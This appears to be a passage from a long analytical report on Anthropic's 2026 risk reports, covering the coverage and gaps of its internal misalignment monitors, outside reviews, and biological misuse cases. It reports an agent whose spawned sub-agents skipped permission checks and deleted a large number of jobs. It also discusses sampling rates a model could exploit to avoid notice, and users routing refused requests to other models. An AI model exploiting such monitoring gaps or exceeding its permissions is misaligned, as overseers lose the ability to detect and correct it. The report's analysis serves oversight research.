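The length of the conversations is only partly reassuring, because the average worker had about 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months and a patient person could spread a project over many short chats. Anthropic makes a similar point when it argues for keeping customers' records for 30 days, because the steps towards a biological weapon may each look harmless. None of this suggests that an attacker was present, but it means the review lowered that probability by less than the phrase "no concerning misuse" implies.

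### What the monitors cover

Anthropic's misalignment argument depends on similar searches of its own staff's use of Claude. The company argues that a misaligned model would attempt harm several times, that many of these attempts would happen in monitored use, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. It doesn't claim to catch every harmful act. The monitors are Claude models that read records of internal use afterwards, and the share they read varies widely by type of traffic.

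| Internal use | Share that monitors read | Attempts needed for a 95% chance that they read at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning from the most common agent software | All | 1 |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
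| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | About 15,000 |

The shares come from the August report, as described by rud.is and thezvi. The last column is the number *n* for which 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ reaches 95%, where *s* is the share. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that a monitor recognises every harmful act it reads. In practice, a second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also removed most of the real cases. Staff then read about 50 agent records a week.

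Anthropic's reasoning about repeated attempts therefore works well for ordinary coding agents and badly for traffic near the bottom of the table. According to rud.is, all the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating came from traffic that monitors sample at 0.2%. Monitors might sample any of an agent's steps, but at that rate they would still miss a 200-step run entirely about two times in three.

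Some internal AI use had no monitoring. Anthropic wasn't logging one employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered this when they noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

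The monitors also depend heavily on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that its training had accidentally rewarded or penalised that reasoning in an estimated 5.1% of the relevant episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, and the company believes it made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor.

thezvi draws the obvious conclusion from these gaps. Anthropic argues that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, but it had not noticed its agents' break-ins until it went looking for them. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Even then its first search missed one of the four, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*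 (2026) acknowledges.

Anthropic accepts that its monitoring is incomplete. Its August report says that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. Anthropic withheld details of the weaknesses to keep them out of search results and training data. When it asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither named them. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but a model that wanted to exploit a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

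After the incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal work by agents running on its frontier models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. In the longer term, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, which it calls "eyes on everything". Its policy ties that plan to when AI can automate research, and by then a model may be much better at avoiding notice.

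The wider coverage should make a clean record more informative from now on, but it can't recover conversations that nobody logged. It would help more if a model couldn't predict where the gaps are. thezvi suggests giving every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks, because the current system skips steps in which an agent uses no tools. A model could use those steps to plan or to try to persuade a user.

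### Who checks the reports

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, but it had not done so when the August report came out. The reviews published so far were therefore optional.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for automated research, even though METR had seen some non-public material. METR was judging the argument, so the risk might still have been very low. By August, Anthropic was less confident in its own assessment because its clearest tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

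In October three METR researchers reviewed the August case on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could therefore test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in the report, but not whether the logs contain something that Anthropic missed. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusion in response to its comments. Anthropic has since announced greater access for outside evaluators, and METR expects different terms for future work.

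Anthropic also asked a copy of Claude Mythos 5 to review the draft and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The model finished in 24 minutes. It first noted its conflict of interest, then judged the misalignment section largely faithful. It also found one part more reassuring than the full record supported, noted repeated failures in a system for keeping certain data out of training, and criticised Anthropic for removing an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A model with that much access can check claims that outsiders can't, but a Claude model's approval is weak evidence here because the risk being assessed is that Claude models might mislead Anthropic about Claude models.

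thezvi welcomed the reports because Anthropic had volunteered embarrassing facts, but the misalignment argument made him slightly less confident that the risk was low. He assumed that the company had presented its best arguments, and he had expected stronger ones.

An earlier check by METR came closer to measuring what the logs might miss. One of its staff spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about. thezvi first took that as good news, then realised it meant Anthropic had been running its monitors despite knowing of worse weaknesses.

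## Biological misuse cases and the limits of testing, 2025 to 2026

The biology classifiers that Anthropic had left off its feedback platforms were a precaution. The company introduced them in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4, based on test results alone. At that time, no AI developer had published a case of anyone using a model to work towards a biological weapon. By the end of 2026, people could check that decision against a large laboratory trial with novices and five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic had published from its own records.

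### Acting on tests alone

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the threat model behind the new safeguards. A person with a basic science or engineering education wants to develop a biological weapon, most likely by recreating a known one. Online information is scattered and often misleading, and a web page can't help when an experiment fails. A capable model could pick out the reliable information, supply know-how that scientists usually teach each other in person, and help solve problems as they come up. Anthropic focused on biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper supplies and equipment have removed some practical obstacles.

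Within a year, Claude went from scoring below experts on a test of virology troubleshooting to comfortably beating them, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. Other companies' models were improving too. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on such questions.

Anthropic also ran trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude Opus 4, which contained far fewer critical failures. A similar outside experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, which suggests that the newer models were more useful.

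Anthropic's only laboratory evidence was a 2024 pilot with eight people, which showed no benefit from Claude. But all the participants did surprisingly well at the basic procedures, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a sign that a lack of practical skill might not stop a novice.

Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could. It therefore added classifiers that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Under this rule, a developer adds safeguards both when the danger is real and when its tests are too weak to tell. That is sensible when a mistake could kill thousands of people, but the safeguards are therefore not evidence that the model was dangerous. Epoch AI, a research institute, considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified,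 although it found that existing tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could develop bioweapons with AI and that they arguably left out important physical obstacles.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The eight-week trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision because Claude Opus 4 was one of the models participants could use. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them laboratory methods or told them which materials they needed. The main sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

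Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had designed the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without it, while a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial couldn't settle whether AI helped people complete the tasks. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

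Other measures mostly favoured AI. With AI, 68.8% of novices succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a statistical model combining all the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of completing the main sequence by an estimated 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that range gives 4.6% to 15.5% with AI. The results are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their chances.

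Participants struggled to get accurate help with the hardest tasks. The models often recommended the wrong DNA or materials, and a novice may not notice such a mistake. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI lost some of their confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

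AI made a much bigger difference in biology tasks that people do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. (The paper's 4.16-fold figure is the increase in the odds of a correct answer, while the percentage rose about 3.4-fold.) The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, where the two groups did about equally well. People can often submit a model's answer to a computer task almost unchanged, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the advice by hand and notice when it is wrong. A developer that relied on written tests in 2025 would probably have overestimated how much its models helped novices with practical work.

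Success in the laboratory trial is only a partial guide to the danger. The trial provided a laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so it left out much of what an attacker would have to do. But an attacker might be more motivated than a paid volunteer and could take longer than eight weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

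The trial suggests that the models helped less than the written tests implied. But it can't rule out that they doubled the success rate, which would be meaningful help, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong in May 2025. The models it used are now well over a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

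In September 2026 Anthropic published what it believed was the first evidence from any company that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists whose research could have served medicine or weapons. Common Dreams, citing NBC News, reports that in every case Anthropic suspected the researchers had ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both.

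| Research | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked the grant application | Later helped to edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest class of models | Mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis |
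| How viruses in the smallpox family evade the immune system, at a state-linked laboratory | Did not block it | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them, with state support | Mostly did not block it | Helped to build both |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not block it | Helped with research and progress reports |

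The same knowledge can serve opposite purposes. Knowing how a virus evades the immune system could help someone weaken the virus for a vaccine or preserve that ability in a weapon. The venom project's stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but its catalogue also included molecules that cause paralysis.

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a single request. Anthropic investigated further because the planned work was at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to AI models. A classifier alert can therefore be useful evidence even when the block works.

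The word "blocked" in headlines such as FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* makes the safeguards sound more effective than they were. In the first case, Anthropic blocked the grant application and banned the accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days, and Claude then helped edit documents from the same research. In the last three cases, the classifiers mostly let the work continue because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude.

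Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for both medicine and weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company did not say how many had this dual potential. If most were ordinary, at most about 17 were not, and the true number may be much smaller.

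This search is a better guide to proportions than the five cases, which Anthropic chose because they were notable. It also supports the innocent explanation for much of the concealment, since most of the work it found was ordinary science. But it covers only one month and only activity that Anthropic could connect to these institutions, so it misses anyone who successfully hid that connection.

### Where blocked users go

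Displacement happens when people respond to a safeguard by moving to another model, account or company. The bird flu researcher stayed with Anthropic but exchanged thousands of messages with its weakest models over several weeks. In the first case, the platform's developer set it up so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered.

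Anthropic saw the same pattern outside biology. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model by collecting the model's answers. Zhipu's staff eventually gave up and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Displacement can still reduce harm. Anthropic judged that the weak models helped the bird flu researcher much less than a stronger one would have. But displacement makes a company's own count of misuse a poor measure of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers a month use a company's best model for dangerous work, and that it raises each one's chance of success by two percentage points. The model then adds two successes a month. After the company blocks this work, 10 researchers move to its weakest model, which adds 0.2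 points, and 90 go to a competitor whose model adds 1.8. The company's count falls by 90%, from 100 to 10, but the added successes fall by only 18%, from 2 to 1.64.

Account counts also don't reliably show how many people are involved. The reseller account in the smallpox-family case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, but a company counting accounts would have recorded one user. It might record a banned operator who returns with new accounts as several users. So "five cases" doesn't mean five people, and comparing it with a later figure wouldn't show whether biological misuse is rising.

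Companies could correct part of this error by comparing records. Anthropic shared its findings from the first case with the other AI companies affected and with governments. A competitor with the technical clues could check how many of the refused requests had reached its own model and how the model had answered. This comparison would still miss anyone using an open-weight model.

### From novices to experts

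By September 2026 Anthropic's threat model for biology was much broader than the one from May 2025.

| | May 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse the model | People with a basic scientific education | Also trained scientists, some with state support |
| What they might make | Known weapons | Also modified viruses and new toxins |
| How the model might help | Finding reliable information and solving practical problems | Also planning research, analysing data and designing molecules |
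| Main safeguard | Classifiers | Classifiers, verified access, checks on accounts and institutions, and stored records |

This change began with test results, before Anthropic published the cases. Tests in 2025 showed that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled researcher with dangerous work. Anthropic could no longer say this of its 2026 models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious user, so Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked.

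When a classifier blocks a biology request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. This frustrated many people with harmless questions, and in August Anthropic narrowed the classifiers. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to Opus 5 by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Because Opus 5 drafted the entire smallpox-family grant application in about an hour, the switch reduces the help a skilled researcher gets but does not eliminate it.

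The cases showed that skilled researchers were willing to go to some trouble to use Claude for work of this kind, and that they were already getting useful help on subjects the classifiers didn't cover. The tests could not have shown either. The second problem is harder to fix because a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher can send the same question, and even a more accurate classifier couldn't tell them apart.

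Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's most capable life sciences model is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic wants information about accounts and institutions to check that users are legitimate, and enough stored data to notice misuse. It lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways state-linked researchers reached its models.

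Verification also has limits. Anthropic notes that the Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A sincere scientist with a real post and a clean record could pass any check on their intentions and still be contributing to a weapon. Checking the institution would work better, but only if someone already knew or suspected its purpose. Attackers have also stolen credentials from Anthropic's business customers, and a thief with a verified scientist's account would get the looser safeguards too.

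It also leaves ordinary scientists in excluded countries with the same reason as before to use resellers, so investigators will keep finding people who hide their location and turn out to be harmless. In permitted countries, it burdens researchers and students who have not gone through verification. The essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* warns that if every new model had the restrictions Fable 5 had at launch, people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework.

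Experts are also harder to study in a trial. A trial can record whether a novice produces a virus, but an expert may well succeed without AI, and the benefit may be that a project takes one year instead of two. Measuring this would take long projects and comparable teams, and for the worst cases the research itself would be dangerous. In the cases here, a grant application that might take a scientist weeks took about an hour, which is a hint of such a gain, but saving time on an application is very different from saving time in the laboratory.

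None of the five cases involved a novice, so real cases have not yet tested the original threat model. This is weak evidence that no such novices exist. Righetti guesses that in a world with 100 million science graduates, about three people a year would try to make an epidemic virus. If a quarter of them used Claude, and Anthropic caught and reported every one, we should expect one case in the 16 months from May 2025 to September 2026. Even under these generous assumptions, the chance of seeing none would be about 37%.

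### Weighing the evidence

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its controls to do work that could serve medicine or weapons. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, or that the cases show an imminent threat from weapons developed with Claude's help. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said it didn't know whether the military institute's research was meant to be weaponised, but that such work at a military institution was concerning.

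Two former US officials who reviewed the report before publication drew stronger conclusions. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Volz that the cases supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI to build pathogens. Weber's description goes beyond the published evidence, which identifies no weapons developer. But both know how such programmes have hidden behind ordinary research, and that history is a good reason to take the cases seriously.

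Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious, telling Gounder that it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The viruses involved are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases. Scientists might hide their identity to keep a weapons programme secret, or because they want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

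The researchers' efforts to hide their location are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so every scientist there who uses it has to get around the restriction, whether they work on vaccines or weapons. Hiding the subject of the work is more suspicious. The scientist in the toxin case told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins and proteins vague in progress reports.

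Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of such researchers work for a weapons programme, and that 60% of those would disguise their subject, compared with 20% of the others. Among 1,000 researchers, 12 of the 20 in weapons programmes and 196 of the other 980 would disguise their subject. Someone who does so then has about a 6% chance of working on weapons. That is about three times the original 2% and could easily justify a ban or a government inquiry, but it would be wrong to announce that the company had caught a weapons programme.

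Outsiders can't replace these invented numbers with real ones. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques. It said the people involved were working scientists and that identifying them could expose them to harm. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic was making more claims "that cannot be verified" and that the media had repeated them without asking questions. The user is right that outsiders can't verify the claims. Koblentz would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, the institution and its funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme, which nobody can do without knowing who the scientist is.

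In the cyber cases, victims and government agencies eventually supplied some independent evidence, but a grant application has no victim to report it. Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the cases, because it uses them to argue for the verified access it now offers. Some of its disclosures were embarrassing, though, including the operator who returned within days of a ban and the research that its classifiers let through. Governments are in the best position to check Anthropic's account, since they received its findings and may have intelligence about the institutions.

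Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. But he noted that its efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks to national security. Gounder added that no US law required Anthropic to publish the cases, so another company with similar records could have kept them to itself.
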